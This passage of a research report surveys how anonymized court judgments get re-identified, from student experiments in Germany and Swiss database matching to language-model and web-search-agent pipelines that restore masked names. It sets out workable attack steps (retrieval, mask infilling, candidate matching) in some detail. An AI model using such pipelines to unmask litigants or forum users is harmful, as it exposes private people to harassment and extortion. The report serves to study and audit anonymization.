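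The man known as A.T. took the site to the Federal Court and won in January 2017. Justice Mosley held that Canada's privacy law for businesses applied to a website in Romania because the judgments, most of the visitors and the people harmed were Canadian. He rejected the journalism defence because Radulescu added no commentary or analysis and demanded payment for removing what he had copied. The law allows businesses to use publicly available court records without consent, but only for purposes directly related to the reason the information is in the record. Exposing litigants to Google searches was not such a purpose, so the site's use of the judgments was unlawful even though they were public.

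Sookman (2017), in *PIPEDA's global extra-territorial jurisdiction*, reports that the judge ordered Radulescu to take down all Canadian decisions containing personal information and to have them cleared from search engines' caches. The judge also awarded damages. How far a Canadian order can bind someone in Romania is a separate question, but Wallace and Rehaag write that the scheme appears to have died out.

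### The Caseway suit

CanLII's next large dispute over copying was with Caseway, a Vancouver AI startup whose chatbot answers questions about Canadian law for subscribers paying $49.99 a month. CanLII sued on 4 November 2024, alleging that Caseway had systematically downloaded its database of some 3.5 million records. It claimed copyright infringement and breach of its terms of use. CanLII does not write the judgments, but it argued that its work in organizing and editing them gave it rights in the result.

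Caseway's founder, Alistair Vigier, denied taking anything from CanLII. He told LawNext (*Major Canadian Legal Research Service Sues AI Startup*, 2024) that his models used "only the pure text directly from court records", and that links to CanLII on the site may have confused people about how it worked.

CanLII and Caseway settled in March 2026 on confidential terms, according to So (2026) in *CanLII settles copyright infringement suit with AI legal assistant Caseway AI*. CanLII said the matter was "fully and finally resolved" in a statement quoted by BetaKit in *Online legal database CanLII and AI startup Caseway settle copyright dispute*. Zhang and Wang note in *CanLII and Caseway Reportedly Settle AI Copyright Dispute* that no court tested the allegations. The suit therefore produced no ruling on whether CanLII has copyright in the judgments it publishes or whether its ban on bulk copying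 could be enforced against an AI developer.

### Open datasets, and the argument for more of them

Part of Canada's case law is available in bulk without CanLII. The Refugee Law Lab, which Rehaag founded at York University in Toronto, offers about 185,000 cases in its *Bulk Legal Datasets*. The licence generally excludes commercial use. Users must also respect the terms of the websites the decisions came from, including requests to keep the decisions out of search engines.

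A newer project, Access to Algorithmic Justice (A2AJ), grew out of the lab. Wallace and Rehaag, who run it, reported in September 2025 that it held over 116,000 decisions. Its *Canadian Legal Data* page now lists more than 180,000, including 50,000 from the Supreme Court of British Columbia. The A2AJ and lab collections overlap heavily, so adding their totals would count many decisions twice. Anyone can download A2AJ's data without registering, and a connector lets AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT search it to answer ordinary questions.

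A2AJ tells users to obey privacy laws and publication bans, and attaches the original source's terms to each decision. Since it does not ask who its users are, it has little ability to check whether they comply.

The collection also combines about 21,000 anonymized decisions from the Immigration and Refugee Board's two refugee divisions with 34,000 Federal Court judgments, most of which name the parties. Some of those judgments review the Board's decisions, so a claimant's story may appear both with and without her name. The overlap is limited because the collection includes only a sample of the Board's decisions. Still, a reader who once had to look for such pairs one at a time could now use a program to compare the whole set.

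Wallace and Rehaag want much more data to be open. They argue that the law societies created CanLII because lawyers with rich clients could search electronic databases while lawyers with poor clients relied on old books. They see the same gap opening again. Large companies such as Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis are building AI tools on their own collections, but a small developer who wants to make a cheap tool for legal clinics cannot use CanLII's free collection. Lexum, which CanLII bought in 2018, has trained its own algorithms on CanLII's documents and invited businesses to try them. A2AJ follows CanLII's terms, so it lacks decisions from many courts that publish only there or through commercial publishers.

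CanLII's fullest answer to this kind of criticism is a 2021 post that predates the paper. In it, Beauchamp-Tremblay and colleagues wrote that CanLII and Lexum had never believed they had clear permission to distribute judgments in bulk or to decide who should get them. They thought judges should make that decision, and Lexum was ready to open bulk access for any court that approved it. In the comments on the post, Colin Lachance, a former head of CanLII, called this position "shameful" and accused the organization of putting its own interests first. Wallace and Rehaag also find the offer hollow, because many courts already let technically skilled users download all their decisions, and neither CanLII nor Lexum has helped anyone else to do so.

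CanLII also has a privacy argument. Its terms of use are meant to balance open access against the interests of people in the cases, whom bulk copying could harm. Globe24h is good evidence of this harm. Wallace and Rehaag call the site "a thinly veiled extortion racket", but A2AJ protects people mostly through conditions that users have to follow voluntarily, and Radulescu disregarded CanLII's conditions. But CanLII's ban on bulk copying did not stop him either.

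## How easily have people re-identified parties without language models?

Law students with a web browser and about half an hour per case recovered a quarter of the masked details they looked for in real German judgments. They recovered a smaller share of people's names. Researchers in Switzerland had far more success in the narrow field of drug pricing, but the parties they identified were companies.

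### Fifty judgments and 54 students

Deuber and colleagues ran the German experiment to find out which masks fail and how much work it takes to defeat them. They recruited 54 law students, on average in their sixth semester, who had read plenty of judgments. Most knew nothing about anonymization. Each student worked alone in a room at the university and could use anything on the open web and in the university's online library, but had no money for paid registers. The researchers deliberately gave no advice on how to proceed, so the set-up is close to a motivated intruder test.

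A student had at most 35 minutes for each decision and could choose which masked strings (pieces of hidden text, such as a name, a street or a date) to attack. For each string, the student recorded the recovered text, links to the sources, the reasoning and a confidence score from 1 to 6. Several students attacked each decision, in varying order, so that neither one person's talent nor practice would skew the results.

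The researchers started with about 356,000 decisions from the websites of the 16 German states. They kept civil and criminal decisions from 2016 to 2020 that were between 2,000 and 4,000 words long, which left about 10,000. They drew 50 of these at random, then swapped some out until the set included every masking technique they wanted to study. They left out the federal courts, whose cases often get a lot of press. Because the set was deliberately varied, the success rates below don't estimate the share of all German judgments in which a student could re-identify the parties.

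### How many masks came off

The 50 decisions contained 484 masked strings. For 184 of them (38%), at least one student gave an answer with a confidence of four or more. The researchers had no original judgments to check against, so two of them, who had more time and legal knowledge than the students, searched for independent evidence on each string. They found enough to settle 120 of the 184, about a quarter of all 484.

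Four or five students attacked each decision, so more than one could recover the same string, and the researchers also counted every attempt separately. The students made 231 attacks, which gave them 2,244 chances to recover a string. They tried 1,047 times and gave 379 confident answers. The researchers confirmed 262 of these answers, found 32 to be wrong, and could not check the other 85.

Of the answers that the researchers could check, 89% were right. The students' overall precision was between 69% and 92%, depending on how many of the 85 answers that the researchers couldn't check were right. Even the lower figure is respectable for beginners working quickly. The mistakes came from misreading sources and not knowing enough law. But the figures cover only answers that students felt fairly sure about, and many of these concern a city or a public authority, where a mistake does less harm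 than accusing the wrong person.

### Real initials were the weakest mask

The table shows how often an attempt on each kind of mask led to a confirmed recovery.

| What the court did | Example | Attempts | Confirmed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a role from the start | "the claimant" | 223 | 31 | 14% |
| Replaced everything with neutral letters or dots | "P. Q." for Los Angeles | 277 | 40 | 14% |
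| Replaced everything with a label | "City1" for Los Angeles | 87 | 20 | 23% |
| Replaced part with neutral characters | "00.00.2021" for a full date | 126 | 33 | 26% |
| Replaced part with a label | "Company1 Inc." for Apple Inc. | 52 | 20 | 38% |
| Kept real initials or another fragment | "J. D." for John Doe | 282 | 118 | 42% |

Real initials were the weakest form of anonymization, accounting for nearly half of all confirmed recoveries. A student who sees "B." for a city can check the cities in the court's district and may find only one that starts with B. Initials can also reveal a street or square, since few towns have two squares whose names shorten to "R.-L.-Platz". Deuber and colleagues conclude that courts should never use real initials, but some German courts still dismiss complaints about poor anonymization because they consider initials sufficient.

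The students chose their own targets and may have picked easy ones, which would inflate the success rates. Counting all 2,244 chances, including the strings that students ignored, lowers every rate without changing the overall pattern. The rate is then 23% for both real initials and partial labels, and 6% for both roles and full neutral replacements.

How much of the gap comes from the masks themselves is less clear. Courts use roles only for certain parties, but they also use initials for streets and cities, which are easier to look up. A student who recovers "A. Street" more often than "the claimant" may have found streets easier to identify than people. The researchers report a significant difference between the mix of masks that students could try to undo and the mix they undid (χ² = 81.9, p < 10⁻¹⁵). But this test counts each attempt as a separate observation, even when four students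 recovered the same street from the same article. The researchers say that their data cannot isolate the effect of each technique.

The researchers also had to infer which letters were real initials, and treated a letter as neutral unless they had evidence that it was real. Some real initials were therefore probably counted in the row for neutral letters, raising its success rate. If so, truly neutral letters protect parties better than the table suggests.

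In this experiment, re-identification attempts succeeded more often against full labels (23%) than against full neutral replacements (14%). A possible explanation is that a label shows the reader what kind of thing to look for. The Text Anonymization Benchmark favors labels over neutral letters because they keep a text readable. The result counts against that preference, but only weakly, because that row has just 20 confirmed recoveries.

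### The facts left in the text did most of the damage

Of the 262 confirmed recoveries, 91 (about a third) were of strings that the court had replaced completely. Because these replacements kept nothing of the original, the students must have worked from other information.

Deuber and colleagues sorted the arguments they had used to verify the answers. Of these, 51% were what they call "unique inference", meaning that unmasked facts in the decision, alone or together with an outside source, fitted only one candidate. For example, if a judgment gives the title of a book, readers can identify the author even if the name is hidden. Another 20% came from the law, which determines which court covers which towns and which judges hear which cases.

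People can also combine these arguments. In one case, the city's initial and the rules on jurisdiction narrowed the candidates to two cities in the court's district that began with "B". The decision also gave the city's population, which was enough to tell them apart because they differed greatly in size.

A few recoveries needed no outside facts. Sometimes a court had masked a name everywhere in the decision except one place. In another case, a party had put the complete original judgment online, which was enough to recover ten masked strings.

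Among outside sources, the students most often cited news sites and blogs (23% of the sources they listed) and the websites of the people and organizations involved (21%). Other court decisions, business directories and reference sites such as wikis accounted for 9% each. Search engines made up only 7%, but the students spent about a quarter of their time on them, mostly to find the other sources.

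When the researchers checked the answers, they relied less on news and more on court decisions. A third of their evidence came from other decisions in the same dispute and from anonymization mistakes in the decision they were trying to re-identify. The students may have overlooked some of this material. An earlier or later court had often masked a detail differently or not at all, so the problem of one case having several versions occurs in practice, not only in the calculation about vets.

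Better masks would therefore fix only part of the problem. If a court replaced every real initial with a neutral letter, the book title and the city's population would still remain. Deuber and colleagues want courts to remove such clues too, for companies as well as people.

### Names of people held up better than places

The results are less alarming for people's names, which matter more to litigants' privacy than streets do. Names made up 37% of the strings that students could attack but only 24% of the confirmed recoveries.

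| What the court had masked | Attempts | Confirmed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of people | 357 | 63 | 18% |
| Names of companies and other organizations | 242 | 47 | 19% |
| Streets | 55 | 16 | 29% |
| Cities | 155 | 53 | 34% |
| Authorities, such as courts and youth welfare offices | 54 | 24 | 44% |
| Countries | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| ID numbers | 36 | 4 | 11% |

The 63 confirmed names probably represent fewer than 63 people, since several students may have found the same person. The researchers also counted lawyers, witnesses and experts together with the parties. Lawyers and medical experts usually have websites advertising what they do, which can make them easier to identify. The closest figure for parties alone is the 14% success rate for roles like "the claimant", because courts used roles only for parties, but some of those parties were companies.

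Counting strings can mislead in the other direction too. Suppose a judgment has ten masked strings and a student recovers only one. The success rate is 10%, but if that string is the claimant's name, the anonymization has failed completely for her. If the student instead recovers nine places and dates, the rate is 90% and she may still be safe, although her anonymity set has shrunk, which makes her easier to identify. To measure the risk to litigants, the researchers would have needed to count how many of the 50 decisions had at least one party correctly named by a student. They do not report that number, and outsiders cannot work it out because the researchers keep the list of decisions secret to protect the people in them.

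### Half an hour and seven euros

An attack took a student 33 minutes on average. About half of that went into reading the decision and filling in the form, and the other 16 minutes into searching. Students gave most of their confident answers within the first 18 or 19 minutes. A student typically tried to identify four or five of the roughly ten masked strings, and the researchers could confirm about one.

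Each student received a EUR 30 voucher, roughly the minimum wage for up to three hours. The vouchers cost EUR 1,620 in total, or EUR 7 per attack. A randomly chosen student found on average 45% of what the whole group confirmed for a given decision. Two students together found 70%, and four found 95%, at a cost of EUR 28. These percentages are relative to what this group found, and a more persistent group might have found more.

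The same vouchers cost about EUR 26 for each of the 63 confirmed names of people. This figure is rough because the vouchers also paid the students to recover cities and companies, and because it excludes the cost of recruiting, instructing and checking the students.

Many students complained that they had too little time, and some wanted access to paid sources. An ex-husband or a journalist interested in one case could spend a whole weekend on it and may already know much of what happened. Other researchers gave their attackers more time, three and a half hours in a test on UK census data and 24 hours in one on medical data. Deuber and colleagues argue that effort as small as their students' must count as "reasonable" in the legal sense, though that is for judges to decide.

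Each decision cost little because student labor was inexpensive and the researchers asked for little. The cost per decision would not fall much with volume, because each additional judgment would take a student another half hour.

### Matching judgments with Swiss databases

Two Swiss studies tried to get around this by using software for the matching. In one, a 2019 study of drug-price disputes, Kerstin Noëlle Vokinger, a law professor at the University of Zurich, and Urs Jakob Mühlematter collected all 122,218 Federal Supreme Court decisions available online for 2000 to 2018. They added material from the Federal Administrative Court and the Federal Office of Public Health, then used an algorithm and some manual searching to find the connections.

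Swissinfo's *Study finds Big Data eliminates confidentiality in court judgements* reported that Vokinger and her co-author had revealed identities "in 84% of the judgments in less than an hour". The 84% refers only to the drug-pricing cases, not to all 100,000 judgments, as Kettiger (2022) makes clear in *Stand der Anonymisierung von Gerichtsurteilen in der Schweiz*. According to Deuber and colleagues, the hour was the limit for each decision. Vokinger herself told Swiss television that anonymization was no longer guaranteed "in certain areas", which is a narrower conclusion than the headline's.

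The second study, by Joel Niklaus and colleagues (2023), dealt with disputes over public contracts. Nyffenegger and colleagues explain that the researchers used regular expressions, which are simple search patterns, to extract project numbers from court decisions, and then looked up those numbers in Simap, the Swiss database of public tenders. A project number serves as a direct identifier because it belongs to only one tender. However, while the study was still in progress, Kettiger, who worked on it, described re-identification as only partly possible. One possible reason is that a project number identifies a contract, but the company that sues is often one that did not win it.

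Both studies identified companies. The students in the German study succeeded in 19% of their attempts on names of companies and other organizations and 18% of their attempts on people, so the results do not suggest that companies are easier to find. Vokinger and Mühlematter had more time than the students, looked only for the company and the drug, and had an official source covering the same products and decisions as the judgments. No comparable public database lists claimants in ordinary dismissal or divorce cases, at least not with the details that their judgments describe.

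### What happened when the targets were individuals

Open Justice vs. Privacy, the Swiss research project behind the procurement study, also tried its method on people. A student seminar paper compared judgments about rail, shipping and aviation accidents with the reports of the Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board. Kettiger says that it was possible to link judgments to reports, but not to identify anyone. The paper was unfinished at the time, so this result is preliminary. A matching report helps identify someone only if it, or something it leads to, contains a name.

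Searching social media did not help either. For a bachelor's thesis in the same project, *Web Scraping for a Database of Court Decision Related Documents*, Schürmann (2022) searched the full Twitter archive for hundreds of Swiss case numbers and found no matches. People may well have discussed those cases without quoting the case number, but a broader keyword search returned mostly irrelevant posts, many from other countries.

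Newspapers were more useful, but working with them was laborious. To test language models, Nyffenegger and colleagues needed Swiss judgments whose subjects they already knew, so they linked rulings to press reports by hand. They searched for distinctive details such as the file number or the length of a prison sentence. Once they found a name in one article, they gathered more, about 100 per ruling. They needed several articles to make a match convincing, because each one revealed different facts about the person. They stopped at seven rulings because few cases were suitable and they could not find a procedure that worked for more than one judgment at a time.

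The team tested only seven cases, chosen because they could be solved, but these show that ordinary newspapers can be enough to identify a person from the facts in a real, officially anonymized Swiss judgment. Re-identification also happens outside research. Nyffenegger and colleagues cite at least 18 requests in Switzerland over about a decade from convicted people who wanted to change their names after being re-identified, though the researchers blame careless media coverage for those re-identifications.

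The Swiss attempts needed a different database and a different search method for each field of law. Based on these early results, Kettiger argued in 2022 that nobody could develop and run a general re-identification tool for judgments at a reasonable cost. He expected success only in well-defined fields, and named case numbers and register numbers as a proven way to re-identify parties.

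## Can a language model recover names from real judgments?

The evidence so far suggests that language models can rarely recover names from real judgments unless someone supplies documents that contain the name. In the largest test on real pseudonymized judgments, language models recovered one name from 7,673 Swiss rulings. In a much smaller test, a model that received newspaper articles along with each ruling identified five of seven people.

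A language model is an obvious candidate for the general re-identification tool that Kettiger thought too costly to build, because you can ask it the same question about a drug-price dispute or a murder trial.

### One name in 7,673 rulings

Nyffenegger and colleagues worked with the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, whose cases reach the newspapers more often than those of lower courts. They used its rulings from 2019, old enough for the models' training data to include news about them. In each ruling they put a mask where the party's name belonged and asked the models to supply the name. The models had no articles to consult, so they could succeed only by recalling something from training or by guessing well. Only the court knew the real names, and one of its staff checked the guesses that looked plausible.

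Two small models specialized in legal text identified only one person. Most of their other output was useless. They often produced single letters, like those the court uses as placeholders, or copied words from the ruling, such as the name of a law firm.

The researchers tested GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, on only 50 of the rulings, chosen because other models had made believable guesses about them. GPT-4 usually output "I don't know", although the researchers had asked for a guess. They suspect that OpenAI had trained it to protect privacy or to avoid making things up, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-4 lacked the names or withheld them.

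The smaller models had a different disadvantage, because the researchers gave them at most the first 10,000 characters of a ruling. Some could read only 512 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 2,000 characters. A Swiss ruling opens with the judges, the case number and the history of the proceedings, so these models may not have reached the facts that could identify anyone. The researchers also had to leave out 915 of the rulings for some models.

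Nobody knows in how many of the 7,673 rulings a perfect attacker could have identified the party. Many concern matters like debt collection that newspapers are unlikely to have covered. If public sources contained enough information to identify the party in only 50 of the rulings, one success would be a recall of 2%, which is still poor but much higher than one in 7,673.

### What counts as the right name

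Nyffenegger and colleagues also had to decide when a guess was close enough to count as correct. For example, the right answer might be Ingrid Vale, the invented vet from Tarnbridge.

| Measure | What it checks | Score for "Ingrid Holt" | Score for "Karin Vale" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial name match | Whether any part of the name is right | 1 | 1 |
| Last name match | Whether the surname is right | 0 | 1 |
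| Weighted score | 0.35 × partial match + 0.65 × last name match | 0.35 | 1 |

A fourth measure, the normalized Levenshtein distance, is the number of single-letter changes needed to turn the guess into the right name, divided by the name's length. A perfect answer scores zero. The guess "Ingrid Vane" is one change away from an 11-character name (counting the space), so its distance is 1/11, or about 0.09.

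These measures are generous. A model could give five names and get full credit if one matched, and "Mill" counted as a correct surname for someone called Miller. The name "Karin Vale" gets a perfect weighted score even though it may belong to a different real person. The researchers acknowledge that a partial match may not identify someone with a common name, and they checked the high-scoring guesses by hand.

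### Famous people are much easier

The researchers had no list of the real names in the Swiss rulings, so they built a second test from 10,000 Wikipedia biographies. They masked the subject's name in each biography, had another program paraphrase the text, and showed the models the first 1,000 characters.

GPT-4 scored 0.71 on partial names, GPT-3.5 scored 0.52, and the best freely available model, mT0, scored 0.37. GPT-4's weighted score was 0.65, from which its score on surnames follows:

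(0.65 − 0.35 × 0.71) / 0.65 ≈ 0.62.

GPT-4's guesses included the right surname for about six people in ten. Memorized sentences do not explain this kind of success very well, since paraphrasing lowered the average partial-name score for five of the better open models only from 0.35 to 0.33.

Larger models did better, as did models that were given more of the text. Instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, helped a lot. Most of the models tested on the Swiss rulings were small, took short inputs and had no instruction tuning, so their failure is unsurprising.

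The Wikipedia scores are weak evidence of how well a model can identify litigants, because the researchers deliberately chose long biographies, whose subjects tend to be well known. The training data probably mentions such a person many times, with their name alongside their career and birthplace. A woman who sued her employer may appear in two articles in a local paper, and a model may retain nothing from them.

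### Seven cases with the newspapers supplied

Retrieval removes the need to remember. For this test the researchers used the seven rulings that they had already solved by hand, and a collection of between 1,700 and 2,000 newspaper articles (the paper gives both figures). The system worked as follows:

1. It cut the articles into passages of 1,000 characters and stored a numerical representation of what each was about.
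2. GPT-3.5 summarized the ruling, keeping the facts that a newspaper would be likely to mention.
3. A search program picked the five passages closest in meaning to the summary.
4. A language model read the summary and the five passages and named the person.

No model identified any of the seven people without the articles. With them, GPT-4 identified five and GPT-3.5 identified four. Each model gave only one full name, and its other correct answers were partial names. Both models missed the two people the researchers had found easiest to identify.

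An increase from zero to five out of seven is large even in so small a sample. It shows that a language model could combine facts from a real ruling with facts from the press to find a name. The success rate is very uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for five out of seven is about 29% to 96%.

The researchers had also done much of the attacker's work in advance. They used the names to gather roughly 700 articles about the seven cases and added only 1,000 unrelated ones, so around 40% of the collection was relevant. Someone trying to identify the parties in an unsolved ruling can't search by name and has to find a few relevant articles among everything the newspapers printed.

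In a June 2024 conference paper, Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded that the risk of re-identification was minimal "for now" for the vast majority of rulings. They also warned that someone who loaded a complete newspaper archive into a language model system might be able to re-identify people on a large scale, but they could not test this because of the cost.

### Filling in the masks one at a time

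A larger test needs judgments whose hidden details the researchers know. The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB) provides real judgments that the European Court of Human Rights had published with the applicants' names. Annotators, not a court, masked the judgments afterwards.

Lucas Georges Gabriel Charpentier, of the University of Oslo, and Pierre Lison, of the Norwegian Computing Center, attacked 127 of these judgments in two studies. Their system does not ask for the applicant's name straight away. As Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, describe it, the system tries to restore every masked string:

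1. A search program compares the masked judgment with a collection of background documents and selects the 100 best matches.
2. The system cuts these into short passages. For each mask, a second search program looks for the most useful ones. Its training has taught it to prefer passages that contain the missing text.
3. A language model reads the best passages and the words around the mask, and proposes what is missing.
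4. The system writes this proposal into the judgment and goes on to the next mask, until none is left.

The system adds each answer to the text it uses to fill later masks. If it correctly fills in the town as "Tarnbridge", it can use that when it looks for the name of the clinic, but a wrong town may lead it to the wrong clinic too.

The researchers varied how much the attacker could look up. The table gives the results for the smaller of their two language models, which they trained specially for this task. A restored string counts as correct only if it matches the original exactly. The last column comes from a separate naming test, described below.

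| Background documents | Direct identifiers restored | Quasi-identifiers restored | Right applicant ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1% | 6% |
| General collection | 1% | 12% | 7% |
| General collection and other judgments, unmasked | 1% | 15% | 5% |
| All of these and the original of the judgment under attack | 29% | 69% | 37% |

The general collection held 28,569 summaries, reports and notices of pending cases from the court. For each judgment under attack, it also held a news article, a blog post and a court report, all written by a language model from the original text. This somewhat favored the attacker, since few real litigants get that much coverage. Even so, the system restored hardly any direct identifiers until it had the original judgment. The second model, a general-purpose one from Mistral, did better than the first with the general collection (6% of direct identifiers)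 but worse with the originals (15%).

TAB is an imperfect test of attacks because the unmasked judgments are online and may have been in the models' training data. Charpentier and Lison warn that this could inflate their results. The first row of the table suggests that it made little difference here, since neither model restored any direct identifiers from memory.

### Reasoning, and several attempts at each mask

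In a follow-up, *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, Charpentier and Lison (2025) tried to improve the attack. They used two versions of Qwen3, a small open model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One version answers immediately, and the other writes out its reasoning first.

They also changed the order in which the system fills the masks. It could work from the top of the judgment down, from the bottom up, at random, or from the easiest mask to the hardest. To find the easy ones, they calculated the entropy of the model's answer,

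H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to each token of the answer. A low value means that the model is fairly sure.

No order was clearly best, so the researchers also ran the attack in several orders and combined the answers by a weighted vote. For each mask, the system adds up the probabilities that the runs gave each answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Suppose two runs propose "Tarnbridge" with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, while a third proposes "Millford" with 0.8. Tarnbridge wins by 0.9 to 0.8, even though the most confident run proposed Millford.

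The table shows the share of strings that the system restored exactly after combining all the orders.

| Version of the model | Direct identifiers, general collection | Quasi-identifiers, general collection | Direct identifiers, originals included | Quasi-identifiers, originals included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 6.9% | 15.2% | 76.9% | 46.3% |
| With reasoning | 6.6% | 16.2% | 81.5% | 55.2% |

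Reasoning helped when the collection included the original judgments, particularly with quasi-identifiers. Without the originals, it did not help with direct identifiers, even though the model took about 25 times as long. Adding the originals raised the share from 6.6% to 81.5%, so the choice of documents mattered far more than the choice of model. However, the researchers tested only one small model, and a larger one might do better with the general collection.

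An outsider normally has no access to the original of a pseudonymized national judgment, so the 81.5% is a worst case. It does occur, as when a party in the German students' experiment put the original online. The 6.6% is probably more relevant for most litigants, and it applies only if detailed accounts of the case exist.

### A restored string is not a name

Direct identifiers include phone numbers and home addresses as well as names, and a judgment names people other than the applicant, so the 81.5% is also not the share of people whom the system identified.

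An example from Charpentier and Lison shows the difference. The opening paragraphs of a judgment against Poland had five masks. With the original in its collection, the smaller model in the first study correctly restored the name of the Polish government's representative and the date on which the court had notified the government. It got the application number and the filing date wrong, and it replaced the applicant's name with that of a different Polish applicant. The model scored two out of five, but anyone who relied on its output would have identified the wrong person as the applicant.

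The first study therefore included the naming test. A separate program received each judgment, with the system's answers filled in, and ranked 127 names, one for each case, by how well they fitted. Picking at random would put the right person first in 0.8% of cases. With all the masks still in place, the program ranked the right person first in seven judgments, or 5.5%. It may have used clues like nationality, since a Polish applicant is more likely to have a Polish name.

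Filling the masks from the general collection raised this to nine judgments with the smaller model and 11 with Mistral's. With the originals available, the best result was 47 of the 127, or 37%. In that set-up, the system had restored 69% of the quasi-identifiers, and the right name was always on the list of 127 candidates. An attacker with an ordinary judgment has no such list. The follow-up study did not repeat the naming test, so it is unclear whether its much higher rate for direct identifiers means that more applicants could be named.

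### Where an attack breaks down

An attack with retrieval succeeds only if some document connects the facts of the case with the name, the search finds that document, and the model then gives the name. The experiments failed at each of these points.

The linking document's importance is clearest in a test that barely needed a language model. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) tested an ordinary text-matching program on masked TAB judgments, giving it a profile of each of the benchmark's 1,268 cases. The program ranked the right case first for 5% of the judgments when the profiles held only metadata, 97% when they held keywords from the case, and 99% when they held text from the case. With more protective masking, the figures for keywords and case text fell only to 87% and 96%.

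Huang and colleagues also calculated how many candidates the attacker would have to keep to include the right one 95% of the time. This number is close to the size of an anonymity set, though it depends on the attacker's method as well as on the text. The attacker typically had to keep all 1,268 candidates when using metadata alone, but only one when using keywords.

Adding a language model made the attack less successful. When the model first reduced the judgment to a short list of clues, the success rate with keyword profiles fell from 97% to 72%. Real attackers would find this harder, because these profiles came from the cases themselves and the right one was always among the candidates. But if an available source closely matches the judgment and gives the name, simple software may be enough to find it.

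The search is a bigger obstacle when sources match less closely. In Charpentier and Lison's first study, 64.5% of the masked strings appeared somewhere in the 100 documents that the system selected from the general collection. For those strings, the ten best passages contained the answer 64.3% of the time. Multiplying the two gives

0.645 × 0.643 ≈ 0.41,

so for about 41% of the masks, the missing text was in the passages that the Mistral model read. The model restored only 11% exactly. The comparison is a little unfair to it, because a passage can contain the right year in a sentence about something else, and because "John Smith" counts as wrong if the original has "Mr John Smith". Still, the gap is wide enough that a better reader could probably recover more strings from the same passages. This is a reason not to treat the low figures from 2025 as a ceiling.

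Whether a model gives the name depends partly on its developer. GPT-4 may have protected some Swiss litigants in 2023 by answering "I don't know", though it did name people once it had the newspaper articles. Newer models seem less likely to refuse. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, asked GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash to identify people from 53 interview transcripts and saw no refusals. Models may respond differently to judgments than to interviews, and a developer could train them to do so, but litigants cannot count on a refusal.

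### No new test on national judgments in 2026

As of early December 2026, no experiment published this year, at least in English, appears to have tested whether a language model could name the parties in pseudonymized national judgments. The Swiss study is still the most direct evidence, and its models date from 2023 or earlier. Researchers have since given models web search, as in *AgentDoxx* (2026), but nobody seems to have repeated the Swiss test with such models.

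Recent work on TAB mostly tests what a model can infer about people, rather than whether it can name them. For *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026), researchers used software to mask nearly all the direct identifiers in 144 of the judgments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still inferred about two-thirds of the personal details they had recorded, such as sex, nationality and occupation. These judgments describe four people each on average, and *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (Duong, Shin and colleagues, 2026) found that when a text describes several people, a model asked about one of them may answer from clues about another.

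The closest thing to a 2026 test on official legal documents is a journalist's experiment on a single case. In May, the Judicial Conference of the United States' *In re Judicial Complaint* (2026) dealt with misconduct by an unnamed federal judge. *Judiciary Tried To Hide ‘Sex In Chambers’ Judge’s Name* describes how the legal news site Above the Law gave the published reports to two AI models with web search. According to passages quoted in the blog post *A.I. helps re-identify anonymized data* (2026), both models arrived at the same judge in about ten minutes. One clue was the term "District Attorney", which ruled out Florida because prosecutors there are called State Attorneys.

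Turley (2026) reported in *Judicial Whodunit* on 28 May that people had already used the clues to identify a likely judge, so the models may have been able to find the name online. Federal judges are also a small group of public officials with well-documented careers, which makes any one of them far easier to identify than a vet who sued her employer.

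## What changes when the model can search the web?

A web-search agent can look for the linking document itself, so nobody has to collect newspaper articles beforehand. In tests on forum profiles and interviews rather than court decisions, the better agents correctly named between a quarter and two-thirds of their targets, but the researchers had mostly picked targets who were easy to find. When one team tried all 1,250 real interviews in a set, it could confirm a name for only 3.4% of them.

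### Naming people from their forum posts

Lermen and colleagues chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose accounts linked to their LinkedIn pages, so that the correct identities were known. A language model summarized each person's posts and removed names, account handles and personal web addresses. It left in details such as universities, age, hobbies and even the names of colleagues. An agent then used the summary to search the web for the person.

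The researchers repeated this with two small groups of Reddit users: academics who used their real names as usernames, and software engineers who had posted their LinkedIn pages to get advice on their CVs. They also tried it on interviews with scientists that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had published with some details redacted.

| Targets | Number | Right name | Wrong name | No answer | Precision | Recall |
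|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 90% | 67% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 72% | 52% |
| Software engineers on Reddit | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 90% | 25% |
| Interviewed scientists | 33 | 9 | 2 | 22 | 82% | 27% |

(The Hacker News outcomes add up to 337, one short of the total.) Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

In the two Reddit groups, the agent's success depended heavily on what people wrote about. The academics mentioned their research interests and universities, while many of the engineers discussed software in general terms, without naming an employer or a project. The agent identified half as large a share of the engineers as of the academics.

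### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

Commercial search tools don't reveal how they choose their results, so these tests can't show how much the language model itself contributed. Lermen and colleagues therefore also built a system without web access, which matches people against a fixed list of candidates in four stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads what a person wrote and notes the facts that could help identify them.
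2. **Search.** A program turns the notes into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and picks the candidates with the most similar embeddings.
3. **Reason.** A language model compares these candidates with the target and chooses one or none. In some tests, a stronger model then checked the choice.
4. **Calibrate.** The system rates how sure it is of each match, and the attacker throws out everything below a chosen level.

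To identify the vet from Tarnbridge, the system would first extract her age, job, town and dismissal from the decision. It might then retrieve the web pages of 50 vets and look for one who left a Tarnbridge clinic in the right year. If two vets fitted equally well, a well-calibrated system would name neither.

In the largest test with LinkedIn, the task was to match each of 987 LinkedIn pages to its owner's account among those of about 89,000 Hacker News users. The table shows recall at two levels of precision. The older method is a statistical one that other researchers used in 2008 to identify Netflix customers from their film ratings.

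| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
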